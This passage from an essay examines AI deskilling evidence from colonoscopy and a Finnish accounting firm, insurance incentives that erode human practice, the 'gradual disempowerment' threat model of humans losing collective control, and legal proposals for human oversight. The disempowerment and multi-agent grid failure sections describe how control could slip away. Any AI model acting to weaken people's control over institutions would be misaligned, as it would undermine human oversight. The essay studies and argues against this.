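The most discussed recent evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor called an endoscopist searches the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen during the search. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied experienced endoscopists at several centres that had begun to use AI routinely, comparing examinations done without AI before and after its introduction. The share of these examinations in which the doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4 percent to 22.4 percent, a drop of about a fifth.

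*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) summarises the objections that followed. The patients in the before and after groups differed in ways that affect detection, the study did not report how long the doctors spent looking, and only 19 doctors took part. Two related measures, the number of adenomas per examination and the detection of advanced growths, did not fall significantly. A real loss of skill should have lowered these too, although a study of this size could miss a modest decline. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) concludes that evidence of this kind does not establish how large or lasting the harm is.

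A Norwegian trial published in June 2026 found no loss of skill. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, while and after they used AI. They counted the examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, a measure that doesn't require a laboratory to confirm what the growth was.

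| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven with 100 to 1,000 earlier colonoscopies | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six with more than 1,000 | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's performance changed significantly between the first phase and the last. The margins of error allow for a drop of about five percentage points in each group, so the trial rules out a collapse in skill but not a moderate decline. Three of the less experienced doctors did only 14, 17 and 25 examinations in the last phase. Doctors who are still learning may also improve over two years for reasons unrelated to AI, which could hide a loss of skill.

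The two studies may not contradict each other, because Budzyń and colleagues tested doctors while they were using AI for other patients, and Pedersen and colleagues tested doctors once they no longer had it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may be temporary. They cite an earlier study by Troya and colleagues, in which doctors' eyes travelled a shorter distance when AI was marking polyps, so doctors may get used to searching less. The experienced Norwegian doctors also found no more polyps with AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it enough to lose any skill.

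The situation that Budzyń and colleagues studied is more relevant to someone who has to take over when a machine breaks down. The machine fails while she is used to having it, and a skill that returns months later does not help the patient she has to examine that afternoon.

A third study, by Okumura and colleagues, covered three years and found that doctors' unassisted detection held steady after AI arrived. Doctors who already found many adenomas kept improving, while those who found few showed no change. Pedersen and colleagues note that three years is long enough for ordinary learning to confound the result.

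Even if the loss is real, patients as a whole may be better off. In a randomised trial of 685 patients that Sánchez reviews, AI raised the share of examinations with an adenoma from 40.4 to 54.8 percent. If that gain of 14.4 points and the loss of 6 points both occurred at one hospital, total detection would rise as long as doctors used AI in at least 30 percent of examinations. A malpractice insurer would then favour AI, and would see claims from the lost skill only when doctors had to work without AI. Doctors who gain nothing from AI, like the experienced ones in Norway, would have nothing to offset any loss.

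### Losing a skill and never acquiring it

All of these doctors had learned to do colonoscopies before they started using the AI. Even the less experienced Norwegians had done at least 100. The studies therefore provide little evidence about people who train with AI from their first day.

*AI as Teammate* (Tsim, Gutoreva and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes deskilling, losing a skill through disuse, from never-skilling, failing to acquire it at all. It also describes mis-skilling, acquiring a flawed skill that looks like the real thing. In one experiment it cites, medical students diagnosed less accurately with misleading AI explanations than with none, and their confidence no longer reflected whether they were right.

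Shen and Tamkin (2026) studied programmers who used AI while learning an unfamiliar code library. According to Singh and colleagues, these programmers gained little speed on average and ended up worse at reading and debugging code by themselves. Bastani and colleagues (2025) found something similar among high school students whose AI tutor had no safeguards against giving them the answers. The students solved more problems with the tutor, but once it was gone they scored below classmates who had never used it.

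Both problems appeared at a Finnish accounting firm. From 2008 its accountants used a program to calculate how much value their clients' buildings and machines lost each year, which Finnish tax rules make unusually awkward to work out. The firm withdrew the program in 2015. Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues (2018), in *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation*, interviewed one accountant who had forgotten how to do the work by hand and another who had never done it without the program.

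Never-skilling is harder to detect than deskilling. Researchers can test the same doctor before and after she starts using AI, but to learn what a trainee would have learned without AI, they need a similar trainee who didn't use it. Once every hospital trains its doctors with AI, that comparison group disappears. The effect also appears late, because older colleagues can make up for the missing skills until they retire. The shrinking specialties that Froomkin and colleagues predicted in 2019 would make this worse, since fewer people would enter training.

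Evidence from older technologies is mixed. Margondai and colleagues cite research finding that pilots who rely on automation keep most of their hand-flying skill but get worse at following the situation, diagnosing failures and deciding what to do next. Those are the skills people need most when they have to take over from the machine. However, two reviews covering 79 and 54 classroom studies found that calculators improved students' mathematical skills. That finding may not apply to current AI systems, because they can also decide what to calculate, which a calculator leaves to the student. Margondai and colleagues treat this as an open question.

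### What a practised person is worth

The value of keeping someone in practice depends on how often the machine fails. In this invented example, a failure costs $500,000 unless someone steps in and prevents the loss. A practised person does so 80 percent of the time and an unpractised one 40 percent, so practice saves an average of $200,000 per failure (40 percent of $500,000).

| Machine fails once in | Expected loss per job, practised person | Expected loss per job, unpractised person | Value of practice per job |
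|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 jobs | $100 | $300 | $200 |
| 10,000 jobs | $10 | $30 | $20 |
| 100,000 jobs | $1 | $3 | $2 |

A worker can stay in practice by doing some of the work herself, more slowly than the machine would. If this costs $20 per job and saves $200,000 each time the machine fails, it saves the firm money only while the machine fails more than once in 10,000 jobs. At one failure in 100,000, practice is worth $2 per job and the firm would drop it, although each failure is as expensive as before.

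On average the firm would be right. A machine that fails once in 100,000 jobs and has an unpractised person as backup loses $3 a job, far less than the $100 a job lost by the worst machine in the table with a practised person as backup. But people caught in the remaining failures are worse off, because 60 percent of those failures now go unrescued instead of 20 percent.

Average losses can understate the value of human practice when failures happen together. Suppose a firm does a million jobs a year and the most reliable machine's failures all come from a shared fault, which strikes once in ten years and spoils 100 jobs at once. The expected loss per job hasn't changed, but the event costs $10 million with practised people and $30 million with unpractised people. If the insurer has to hold the extra $20 million as capital, at 10 percent a year, that adds $2 million annually, or $2 a job,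 which doubles the value of practice from $2 to $4. Shared faults therefore give insurers an additional reason to care about human skill, though in this case $4 is still well below the $20 a job that practice would cost.

A reliable machine also gives its supervisor little practice at handling failures. Someone who supervises 10,000 jobs a year sees ten failures a year at the highest failure rate in the table and one every ten years at the lowest.

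### Why a firm might let the skill go

Singh and colleagues turn this choice into a mathematical model. A firm uses a machine over two periods and decides how much of the work to route through an employee. The machine does a share α of a standard workload correctly when it works, and it fails with probability π. The employee working alone gets a share s right, which is less than α. If the firm involves her to a degree h, between 0 and 1, output while the machine works is

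α + δh(s − α)

where δ measures how much her involvement affects the result. Because s is below α, involving her always lowers output today. When the machine fails, she does the work alone and output is s.

From one period to the next, her skill changes by

(1 − π) × [h(φπ + γ) − γ] × (α − s)

where φ is the rate at which she learns and γ the rate at which unused skill fades. She learns most when the machine works often enough to learn from and fails often enough to give her practice. Her skill stays level when h equals γ/(φπ + γ). With φ at 0.5 and γ at 0.3, which Singh and colleagues use in an illustration, that means involving her in 57 percent of the work if the machine fails 45 percent of the time. If it fails 10 percent of the time, the figure is 86 percent, and if it fails 1 percent of the time, 98 percent. A more reliable machine therefore makes her skill more expensive to maintain,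 at the same time as it makes that skill less useful.

The firm gives up output in the first period only if her skill will earn it back when the machine fails in the second. Leaving aside the higher wage that a more skilled employee earns, this requires

β × π₂ × (φπ₁ + γ) > δ

where β discounts future income, and π₁ and π₂ are the failure rates in the two periods. With the values from the same illustration, the firm stops paying for anybody's practice once it expects the machine to fail less than about 10 percent of the time. These values show the mechanism and do not come from real firms, so the 10 percent is no forecast. The direction is what matters: as π₂ falls, so does the reason to keep people in practice. Whether the machine gets better at the work it does successfully makes no difference to this decision.

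A firm that does pay for practice concentrates it on its least skilled employees, because they have the most to learn and cost the least to bring up to an adequate level. The firm only wants a backup for the machine, so it has no use for greater skill. In the illustration, an adequate employee is about half as good as the machine.

This changes when employees can leave. Singh and colleagues assume that rival firms pay the same market wage, so they compete by offering jobs that build skill. Firms then use practice to attract staff, and can shift it towards the most skilled of the people who are still worse than the machine. Extra skill raises these people's future wages most, and involving them reduces output least. The best staff would keep their skills, while beginners would do little but watch and so would never become skilled, which is known as never-skilling.

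The total amount of practice depends on how strongly people choose jobs for the skill they build. If skill hardly affects their choice, firms give less practice than they would if nobody could leave, because a trained employee may take her skill to a competitor. If it affects their choice strongly, a more capable machine can even increase practice, because people have more to learn from it. The effect of greater reliability is less certain. In one illustration, practice peaks when the machine fails about half the time. A machine put in charge of scans or trucks would fail less often than that, so with the illustration's values, every further gain in reliability reduces practice.

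The model leaves out liability, so when the machine fails, the firm loses only the output that the employee cannot produce. In the rescue example, a single failure could cost $500,000. If the firm or its insurer had to pay that, the firm would have a much stronger reason to keep the employee in practice. A disclaimer that leaves the cost to the customer would remove that added reason.

Caosun and Aral (2026) reach a bleaker result with a model of a single decision-maker who chooses how heavily to use AI over time. According to Singh and colleagues' summary, even a decision-maker who looks ahead can rationally choose a path that leads to long-run skill loss. Caosun and Aral call this an "augmentation trap".

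An invented example shows how that can happen without anyone making a mistake. A firm saves $100,000 a year by using AI for everything. From the eleventh year on, it also loses $150,000 a year to errors that its staff can no longer catch. If the firm discounts the future at 10 percent a year, the savings are worth $1 million today and the losses about $580,000. It therefore goes ahead, knowing that after ten years it will be $50,000 a year worse off than if it had never adopted AI. At 3 percent, the losses outweigh the savings, and the firm would not go ahead. Managers who expect to change jobs within five years have even less reason to count the losses.

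### How lost practice could feed back into premiums

If people who get less practice make more costly mistakes, insurers will charge more for human work. The wider gap between premiums for human and machine work then gives firms a reason to reduce human work further, so people get even less practice. Nobody has observed this whole loop, and the evidence for its parts is uneven.

| Step | Evidence so far |
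|---|---|
| Using the machine reduces practice | Well documented, as at the Finnish accounting firm |
| Less practice reduces skill | Mixed for colonoscopy, stronger for learners, long-standing in aviation |
| Less skill leads to more claims | Indirect: endoscopists who find fewer adenomas have more patients who later develop bowel cancer |
| More claims raise the premium for human work | Ordinary insurance practice, but no known case in which lost skill was the cause |
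| A wider premium gap reduces human work | None yet, even for the car insurance discounts |

The third step is slow and uncertain. A cancer that a doctor misses today may not lead to a claim for years, and under class rating, colleagues who have kept up their skill then share the cost.

A harder mix of patients can also feed the loop, even if doctors lose no skill. Suppose a doctor sees 900 easy patients a year, with one error in every 1,000, and 100 difficult ones, with one error in every 50. She makes about three errors. If a machine takes the easy patients and she sees 1,000 difficult ones instead, she makes 20. An insurer that charges per doctor would see her claims rise almost sevenfold.

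Whether this loop levels off depends on how much each round adds to the next. In another invented case, a new discount lowers the machine's premium by $1 per job, so clinics hand 5 percent of their jobs to the machine, and the lost practice adds 40 cents to the premium for human work. Those 40 cents move another 2 percent of jobs, which adds 16 cents, and the increases keep shrinking until the gap is $1.67 wider and about 8 percent of jobs have moved. If each dollar added to the gap led to more than another dollar, the shift would continue until the machine did all the work. No published data show which case is closer to reality.

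The loop can also slow down when a machine relies on a person to rescue its failures, because her lost skill then raises the machine's losses as well as her own. In the rescue example, a machine that fails once in 1,000 jobs loses $100 a job with a practised person behind it and $300 with an unpractised one. Its insurer would notice and raise its premium, which narrows the gap. If the machine fails only once in 100,000 jobs, its losses rise by just $2 a job and its premium hardly changes. The effect therefore weakens as machines improve.

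### What taking control back requires

Organisations seldom find out how much skill they have kept, because they seldom turn off a working system. The Finnish firm turned its system off to simplify its software. *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) reconstructs the consequences from 25 interviews, including some with the program's supplier and an outside expert.

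For seven years the program had made almost no mistakes. It came with explanations of its calculations, but the accountants rarely opened them. One employee attended the outside training and passed on the lessons, and the others could skip it. One of them recalled tuning out during the sessions in the office. The accountants remained legally responsible for reports they submitted without checking, but one said later that "there was no danger" because the program worked.

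The replacement system had no equivalent function, so the accountants went back to spreadsheets. Some months later, clients and the tax agency began asking why the figures didn't match. The old program had made an adjustment that nobody knew was necessary, so nobody had made it since. A client asked how it could trust the firm's figures at all.

The firm lacked people as well as skill. The employee who knew most about the subject had disliked the decision to drop the program and left soon after it. The firm then had too few people who understood the work, and one accountant who had handled these assets as a sideline now spent most of her time on them. Such a shortage can occur even where everyone is competent. A hospital with 40,000 scans a year might replace two of its four radiologists with a machine. If each radiologist can read 10,000 scans a year, the remaining two could read only half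 of the scans when the machine stopped, however good they were.

Practice is worth less when a firm has too few people. If the shared fault spoils 100 jobs at once and the firm has enough people to reach only 25 of them in time, practised people rescue 20 jobs and unpractised people rescue 10. That difference is worth $5 million, compared with $20 million if the firm could reach them all in time.

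The accountants also lacked authority. They wanted the new system to include the old functions, but managers made the decision, and the accountants couldn't say exactly what they needed because they didn't know everything the old program had done. In other settings, the person on duty may see that the machine is wrong but have no power to stop it. She may also expect blame for stopping it, as a doctor might for wrongly overriding an AI.

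The firm was lucky in what it still had. The accountants could open old client files in an offline copy of the program, and they exported its forms to work out how it had reached its results. Their spreadsheets were slow but adequate. The supplier was still in business and sent consultants, who found the missing adjustment and produced correct reports before the authorities imposed penalties. An organisation that rents an AI model over the internet might have none of this. If the supplier withdraws the model or goes bankrupt, the records of how the model reached its decisions may disappear too, and every other customer will be looking for help in the same week.

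To rebuild these skills, the firm made training compulsory, held workshops on sample cases and had the accountants write manuals. By the middle of 2017, about two years after the withdrawal, their skills were clearly improving. The firm could take two years because late corrections to a tax report are embarrassing but usually possible. Staff at a clinic with patients waiting would have only hours, and anyone taking over a truck whose software fails on a motorway would have only seconds.

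The study covers one firm, and only three of the people interviewed had used both systems. The researchers relied on employees' memories and did not test their skills. Frimpong (2026), in *AI Debris*, argues more generally that removing an AI system does not restore the human ability it displaced, but the argument rests partly on the same accounting firm, so it adds little independent evidence. Frimpong also notes that people rarely record what happens after an AI system is withdrawn. Amazon abandoned an experimental hiring tool because it was biased against women, and no independently verified account shows whether three years of its scores had changed how the company's recruiters judged applicants.

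## 2025 and 2026: whether many separate choices add up to a loss of human control

The Finnish accounting firm could relearn its lost skill because people elsewhere still had it. The tax agency noticed the errors, and the supplier's consultants knew how to fix them. If every firm and agency had handed the same work to the same program, there might have been nobody left to notice the errors or fix them. In the same way, choices that make sense to each person who pays for them could leave people collectively unable to control the institutions they depend on.

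### How institutions could stop needing people

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that many separate choices could add up to a loss of human control without any AI system seizing power. They give two reasons why economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well. People steer them deliberately by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. Institutions also need people's work and cooperation, so whoever runs them has a reason to keep people healthy, educated and willing. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence is easy to underrate because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

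About 60 percent of American GDP goes to paying for labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70 percent. Firms produce what people want because people spend their wages on it. As AI takes over the work, workers earn a smaller share of the money, and firms have less reason to produce what they want. Competition also pushes firms to hand over decisions as well as tasks, since competitors with less human oversight can act faster and more cheaply. And once people expect a machine to take over a job, they have less reason to train for it, which makes the takeover more likely.

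Governments need taxpayers, officials, police and soldiers, any of whom can refuse to cooperate. States that live on oil revenue depend less on their citizens' taxes and are less responsive to their citizens. Kulveit and colleagues expect the same of states that live on taxes from AI profits. If AI drafted the laws and helped to decide cases, people might struggle to use the courts without a machine's help. Harmful ideas have so far needed people to spread them, so an idea that ruined its followers tended to die out with them, but AI systems could keep such an idea going without human followers.

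These changes can reinforce one another. A company that profits from replacing workers can spend those profits lobbying for laws that let it replace more. Remedies can also move the problem elsewhere. If a government taxes AI profits to pay everyone an income, people have enough to live on, but they then rely on a government that no longer needs their taxes.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people stay rich, perhaps richer than today, but decide less and less, and economic growth may hide the change. In absolute disempowerment, they can no longer meet basic needs. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a path to absolute disempowerment in which AI takes people's jobs until they cannot afford to live. Insurance is more relevant to relative disempowerment, since someone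 who gives up driving because of the premium may be no poorer.

### Resistance, and what experts expect

The main objection is that people would fight back. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises such scenarios for including only feedback loops that make things worse, so that society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. He borrows the historian Alex Roland's image of technology as opening a door that people can choose whether to go through. People also act on what they expect. Customers who believe a bank will fail can cause its failure by withdrawing their money, and workers who believe AI will replace them may organise against it long before it can. Jedlička therefore thinks some of the most serious disruption could come from the expectation of advanced AI, as well as from the technology itself.

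Kulveit and colleagues partly anticipated this objection. They ask whether people would notice and coordinate to stop the process, and answer that the companies gaining from automation also gain the means to influence politics and public opinion. A country that holds back may also fall behind one that doesn't. Their argument makes a good case that this pressure exists and would be difficult to resist, but it doesn't show that resistance would fail.

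Insurance has already met this kind of resistance. In 1988 California's voters passed Proposition 103, which ordered car insurers to cut their rates by 20 percent and made the state's insurance commissioner an elected official. New York's rejection of a Tesla-only car insurer in 2026 also slowed the splitting of the market, whatever its purpose. But both cases involved something specific that people could oppose. They have much less to oppose in a discount for letting the car drive itself, because people who keep driving can pay the same as before even as the gap between the two prices grows for years.

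Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 272 experts between September and November 2025 about how seriously they take 24 risks from AI. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's reasons and can then revise their answers. One of the risks was "loss of human agency", which covers people delegating key decisions to AI and AI making decisions that reduce people's control.

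The experts rated five other risks as more severe over the next five years: dangerous capabilities, competition between developers, weapons and cyberattacks, concentrated power, and false information. Even so, they put the chance that a loss of agency would lead to catastrophe by 2030 at between 5 and 10 percent on average, assuming that governments and companies take cost-effective precautions. A catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or the collapse of democracy worldwide.

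That estimate calls for caution because the experts gave all 24 risks at least a 5 percent chance, and Saeri and colleagues note that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than people with a record of accurate forecasts do. The survey may also have understated this risk compared with the others. Saeri and colleagues warn that experts may find it easier to picture a security disaster reaching the catastrophic threshold than a gradual social change, and a slow process could be well under way by 2030 without having reached it. One expert chose loss of agency as a top concern because it would probably be neglected during the next five years, when it might be possible to prevent the worst outcomes. Another, who mentioned gradual disempowerment by name, put the chance of catastrophe at 10 percent without extra precautions and 5 percent with them.

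Large companies say little about the subject in public. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Unmitigated?*, searched the public documents of 200 of the world's largest listed companies for the same 24 risks. Of the top 100, 41 acknowledged the risk of discrimination by AI, while four, all in the information sector, acknowledged the loss of human agency. None of the 39 banks, insurers and other financial firms in the sample mentioned the loss of human agency. A company can manage a risk without writing about it, but an insurer has little commercial reason to investigate a loss that never leads to a claim.

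### What insurance adds to the argument

Kulveit and colleagues argue that firms replace people mainly because machines are cheaper and faster and because competitors are doing the same. They do not mention insurance or liability. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) comes closer to the insurance argument. It predicts that institutions that treat human judgement as an expensive bottleneck will "rationally optimize it away". An insurance premium is one place where that expense would have an explicit price.

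Premiums can put pressure on people who face no competition. A household that steers its own car has no rival to put it out of business, but it still gets an insurance bill. Compulsory cover adds to the pressure because people must pay the premium to take part at all. The owner of a small trucking firm might keep her drivers for years by accepting lower profits, but she could not let them drive if insurers refused to cover human drivers.

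It would also be hard to say that anyone had done wrong. The insurer can show the regulator that human drivers cause more claims, and the employer can point to fewer injuries. Anyone who objected would seem to be arguing for more accidents. Kulveit and colleagues say that people can lose influence simply because individuals and institutions follow their local incentives. A premium based on accurate claims data is one such incentive, and it is easier to defend than most.

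For now, though, insurance works against the process they describe. They point out that employing people involves minimum wages, safety rules and payroll taxes, while using AI involves few equivalent costs. Insurance often reverses that advantage, because many insurers still charge extra for AI or exclude it. In paid work, premiums also matter much less than wages. Insurance therefore strengthens their argument most where nobody is paid for the task, as in private driving, or where people cannot work without cover.

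### The cost of losing the way back

Nobody pays an insurance premium for making it harder to return to human work. In an invented example, 100 hospitals use the same machine to read scans. Each can also keep a practised human team for $1 million a year. Each year there is a 2 percent chance that regulators have to withdraw the machine. If at least 30 hospitals still have teams, those teams can read the urgent scans and retrain staff at the other hospitals. With fewer than 30, the delays do $4 billion of harm, which averages $80 million a year given the 2 percent chance of withdrawal.

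| Hospitals that keep a team | Cost of the teams per year | Expected harm per year | Total per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $100 million | $0 | $100 million |
| 30 | $30 million | $0 | $30 million |
| 29 | $29 million | $80 million | $109 million |
| None | $0 | $80 million | $80 million |

The first 70 hospitals to close their teams save $70 million a year and harm nobody. The next closure saves one hospital $1 million and costs the public $80 million. But if the harm is spread evenly, that hospital and its patients bear only a hundredth of it, or $800,000, so even a hospital that cares about its own patients would close its team. The other 29 hospitals then have no reason to keep their teams, since 29 teams are too few to prevent the harm.

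Liability insurance would not correct this. A patient harmed by the delay would have to show that her hospital had been negligent, and the hospital could answer that it had done what most others did. Its insurer would therefore expect few successful claims and charge little or nothing extra for the lack of a team. A single insurer that covered all 100 hospitals and had to pay the whole $4 billion would pay for 30 teams. But competing insurers each cover only some of the hospitals, and one that required a team would lose customers to one that didn't.

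Real harm would grow more gradually than it does at the cut-off in this example. The table also shows that closing every team is better than keeping every team. Automating is the right choice for most of the hospitals, but nothing stops the pressure to automate at the thirtieth hospital.

A country might also want its doctors back for reasons unrelated to failure, such as a decision that every patient should have the right to a human opinion. Insurers would not have included this possibility in their premiums, because it involves no accident and therefore no claim. Yet if the teams had gone, the right would mean little for about ten years, the time it takes to train a radiologist from the start of medical school.

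Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023) similarly argue in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* that an AI system can do exactly what people intend and still leave them with less control, partly because it influences what they come to want. In their simulations, AI changed people's values drastically even when its influence was ten to a hundred times weaker than other influences. They conclude that designers must protect agency as a separate goal, because serving people's wishes will not protect it automatically. Reducing expected insurance losses won't protect it either, because premiums are based on claims, and losing the power to choose differently later doesn't produce a claim.

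### What insurance cannot take away

Insurers have no influence over most of what Kulveit and colleagues fear about the state. National governments seldom buy liability insurance, because they can spread their losses over all taxpayers, and armies don't consult insurers about who should give the order to fire. Many towns do buy cover, including for their police, so insurers have some influence over local government. Large companies often bear their own losses too. Paying for accidents still gives them a reason to prefer safer machines, but no insurer can make them use one.

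Being priced out of driving is also a much smaller loss than losing the right to vote, which a person cannot vote to get back. Someone who can no longer afford to drive can still vote for a politician who promises to cap premiums or subsidise human drivers, as Californians voted to cut their rates. While political power stays with people, they can in principle undo what insurance has done, although the hospital example suggests this could take a long time.

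Machines that prevent accidents also give people freedom. A person who avoids losing the use of her legs in a crash keeps far more control over her life than she gives up by not driving. A blind person who can ride alone in a driverless car gains a freedom she never had. These gains go to identifiable people right away, and they should be counted alongside the loss of collective control, which is spread thinly and may never come.

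People can delegate a task without losing control over their lives. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, treats deference to AI as harmless in itself but disempowering when, for example, it gives people a distorted picture of reality or value judgements that are not really their own. A passenger in a self-driving car still chooses the destination, but a judge who asks a machine what sentence would be fair is handing over the value judgement itself.

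### Driver, diagnostician, grid operator and judge

The jobs that insurers can influence most are not the ones that matter most to collective control. The comparison below ranks four jobs on both counts, based on rough judgements for the United States.

| Role | How far insurance reaches | How much collective control depends on it |
|---|---|---|
| Driver | Very far: cover is compulsory almost everywhere, and some insurers already charge less when the machine drives | Little, unless a few companies control most cars |
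| Diagnostician | Far: hospitals commonly require malpractice cover, though no known policy yet charges doctors less for using AI | Moderately: someone has to notice when the machine's medicine is wrong |
| Grid operator | Partly: utilities buy cover but also bear losses themselves, and regulators set many of the rules | Heavily: almost everything else needs electricity |
| Judge | Hardly at all: people generally cannot sue judges for their rulings | Very heavily: courts can correct decisions made elsewhere |

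Human driving matters little to collective control as long as passengers can go where they like. That could change if a handful of companies ran most of the cars. A government that wanted to keep protesters out of the capital would then need the cooperation of only a few firms, whereas today it would have to stop thousands of drivers. Kulveit and colleagues make the same point about soldiers, who can each refuse an order. This danger is remote compared with ordinary crashes, and the public could guard against it without everyone having to keep driving.

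Insurance seems more likely to do lasting damage in the diagnostician's role than in the other three. Insurers already strongly influence doctors, and medicine needs people who can tell when the machine is wrong. Even if every hospital kept some doctors, insurance could make it risky for them to disagree with the machine, and the profession could lose the ability to correct it, as Froomkin and colleagues feared.

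A grid operator keeps supply and demand in balance and, in an emergency, decides which areas lose power. American utilities' terms of service often limit what customers can claim after a blackout, so the utility's insurance premium reflects only a small part of the harm. If a blackout would cost the public $1 billion but lead to only $20 million in successful claims, and having a person in the control room cuts the yearly chance of one by half a percentage point, that person saves the public $5 million a year on average but saves the insurer only $100,000. Staffing one post around the clock takes about five people, at perhaps $750,000 a year. The insurer's saving would not cover that, so the post depends on regulators or on the utility's own caution.

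Adding more AI systems could make the grid harder to control and to insure. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) warn in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* that interactions between different organisations' AI agents can cause failures that no single organisation's controls can reach. If agents working for power stations, traders and large electricity users together destabilised the supply, each insurer might find that the company it covered had done nothing unusual.

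Insurance has almost no direct influence on judges, but the other three roles depend on them. Courts decide whether a driver was negligent, whether a doctor may overrule a machine and whether an AI exclusion means what the insurer says it means. If courts come to rely on machines for their rulings, backlogs and tight budgets are more likely causes than premiums. Insurers could still affect courts indirectly, because they usually pay for the defence in liability cases and have a large say in when to settle. An insurer that used AI to settle nearly every claim quickly would save money, and most claimants might be glad of it. Judges would then hear fewer disputes, including fewer in which they might have ruled that a person was right to overrule the machine.

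## Proposals from 2019 to 2026 for keeping people able to decide and take over

Lawmakers, courts and insurers can all change what it costs a person to overrule a machine. In 2019, Froomkin and colleagues argued that malpractice law would push doctors out of diagnosis, and they looked for ways to prevent this. They wanted a remedy that would withstand financial as well as legal pressure.

### Changing malpractice law

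One remedy would make a doctor who overrules the machine liable for doing so only if she was grossly negligent, which in practice means that her decision was indefensible. She would still be liable for failing to consult the machine, or for following it when she should have overruled it. Froomkin and colleagues also consider keeping the machine's diagnosis out of evidence, but they expect jurors would soon want to know what it was.

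The protection can easily go too far. In the earlier hypothetical example, a doctor had to be 80 percent sure of her own choice before overriding the machine became legally safer for her. Suppose the new rule cuts the share of wrong overrides that juries punish from 60 percent to 5 percent, while they still punish 15 percent of her mistakes in following the machine. Overriding then becomes safer for her at 25 percent. If she is between 25 and 50 percent sure, she has a legal incentive to overrule a machine that is probably right.

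The patients she harms this way would have been better off under the old rule, and nobody can predict how many there would be. In return, her overrides add human decisions to the data that machines learn from. But the machine learns from an override only when she was right and it was wrong, which happens less often as the machine improves.

Froomkin and colleagues prefer a standard of care that requires hospitals to use the machine and have a doctor meaningfully review its diagnosis, so a hospital that used the machine alone would fall below the standard. A patient could not win just by showing that the doctor had departed from the machine's diagnosis, but the doctor would have to justify her decision on the facts, as she does today. If juries punished wrong overrides and wrong agreement equally often, the doctor in the example would best protect herself by choosing whichever option she thought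 more likely to be right. That is roughly why Froomkin and colleagues expect this rule to produce a better rate of overrides than the protection would.

The rule also prevents a hospital from saving a doctor's salary by replacing her with a cheaper machine, which legal protection for doctors who override machines would not do. This makes the remedy expensive. In the invented clinic, a scan cost $30.40 with the machine and a reviewer and $21 with the machine alone, so a clinic with 10,000 scans a year would pay $94,000 more to keep the reviewer. Froomkin and colleagues accept that some patients might be unable to afford care they could otherwise have had. They also admit that "meaningful" is vague and would leave courts to define it case by case. A court would eventually have to decide, for example, whether 20 seconds per scan is enough.

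A cheaper idea is to tax machine diagnosis and spend the money on a reserve corps of radiologists, based at the National Institutes of Health or spread among teaching hospitals. The corps would check the machines' accuracy, label new training data, do research and help in medical emergencies. As an invented example, 500 radiologists at $600,000 each would cost $300 million a year, or $3 a scan if machines read 100 million scans a year. Even with the tax, a machine would cost a clinic far less than a radiologist, so the tax would fund the corps without keeping radiologists in ordinary clinics.

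The corps could not use market demand to judge how many experts it needs. It would also have to find people trained in both medicine and machine learning and give them enough work. Froomkin and colleagues raise similar doubts about leaving the job to the companies that sell the machines. MRI scanners averaged more than 11 years old in 2013, so a company might have to pay its doctors for years before a new scanner required new labels. In the meantime, the doctors could read the same scans as the machine and compare results, if enough good doctors wanted a job without patients.

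Froomkin and colleagues also considered using several machines built in different ways, much as forecasters combine several hurricane models. Disagreements between the machines could reveal errors that would go unnoticed with only one. But high fixed costs and exclusive patient data favour a market with one or two suppliers, so lawmakers might have to force companies to share their data, and even then having competing machines would not keep doctors in practice.

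### European rights to a human

European law addresses the problem through rights and product rules. Article 22 of the EU's data protection regulation, the GDPR, gives people a right not to be subject to significant decisions, such as a loan refusal, made solely by automated processing. The right has exceptions for contracts, consent and decisions that a law authorises. Under the contract and consent exceptions, people can still contest the decision and ask for a human to step in.

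A company could try to avoid the rule by having an employee approve whatever the machine decides. In 2023 the EU's highest court made that harder by ruling that a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. But the law may soon loosen. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objects to a European Commission proposal that it says would move Article 22 away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. A draft compromise among the member states appeared to drop that change, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced the governments' agreed position on the wider package on October 21. Negotiations come next, according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*.

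A right to ask for a human gives staff practice only on the cases where someone uses it. If a lender makes 100,000 automated decisions a year and one applicant in 200 objects, its staff see 500 cases. That might keep one or two loan officers busy for part of the year. Most of the cases would be refusals, so the officers would get little practice at recognising a good loan that looks ordinary.

Under Article 14 of the EU AI Act, the person overseeing a high-risk AI system must be able to disregard or reverse its output and stop it safely (European Commission, *Article 14*). The Act's high-risk category includes medical devices, safety systems for the electricity supply and tools that help judges interpret the law, so the rule covers some roles where insurers have little influence. When an AI system identifies someone from biometric data, such as a face, two competent people generally have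 to confirm the match separately before anyone acts on it. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) adds that overseers should understand the system's limits and stay aware of their own tendency to trust it too much.

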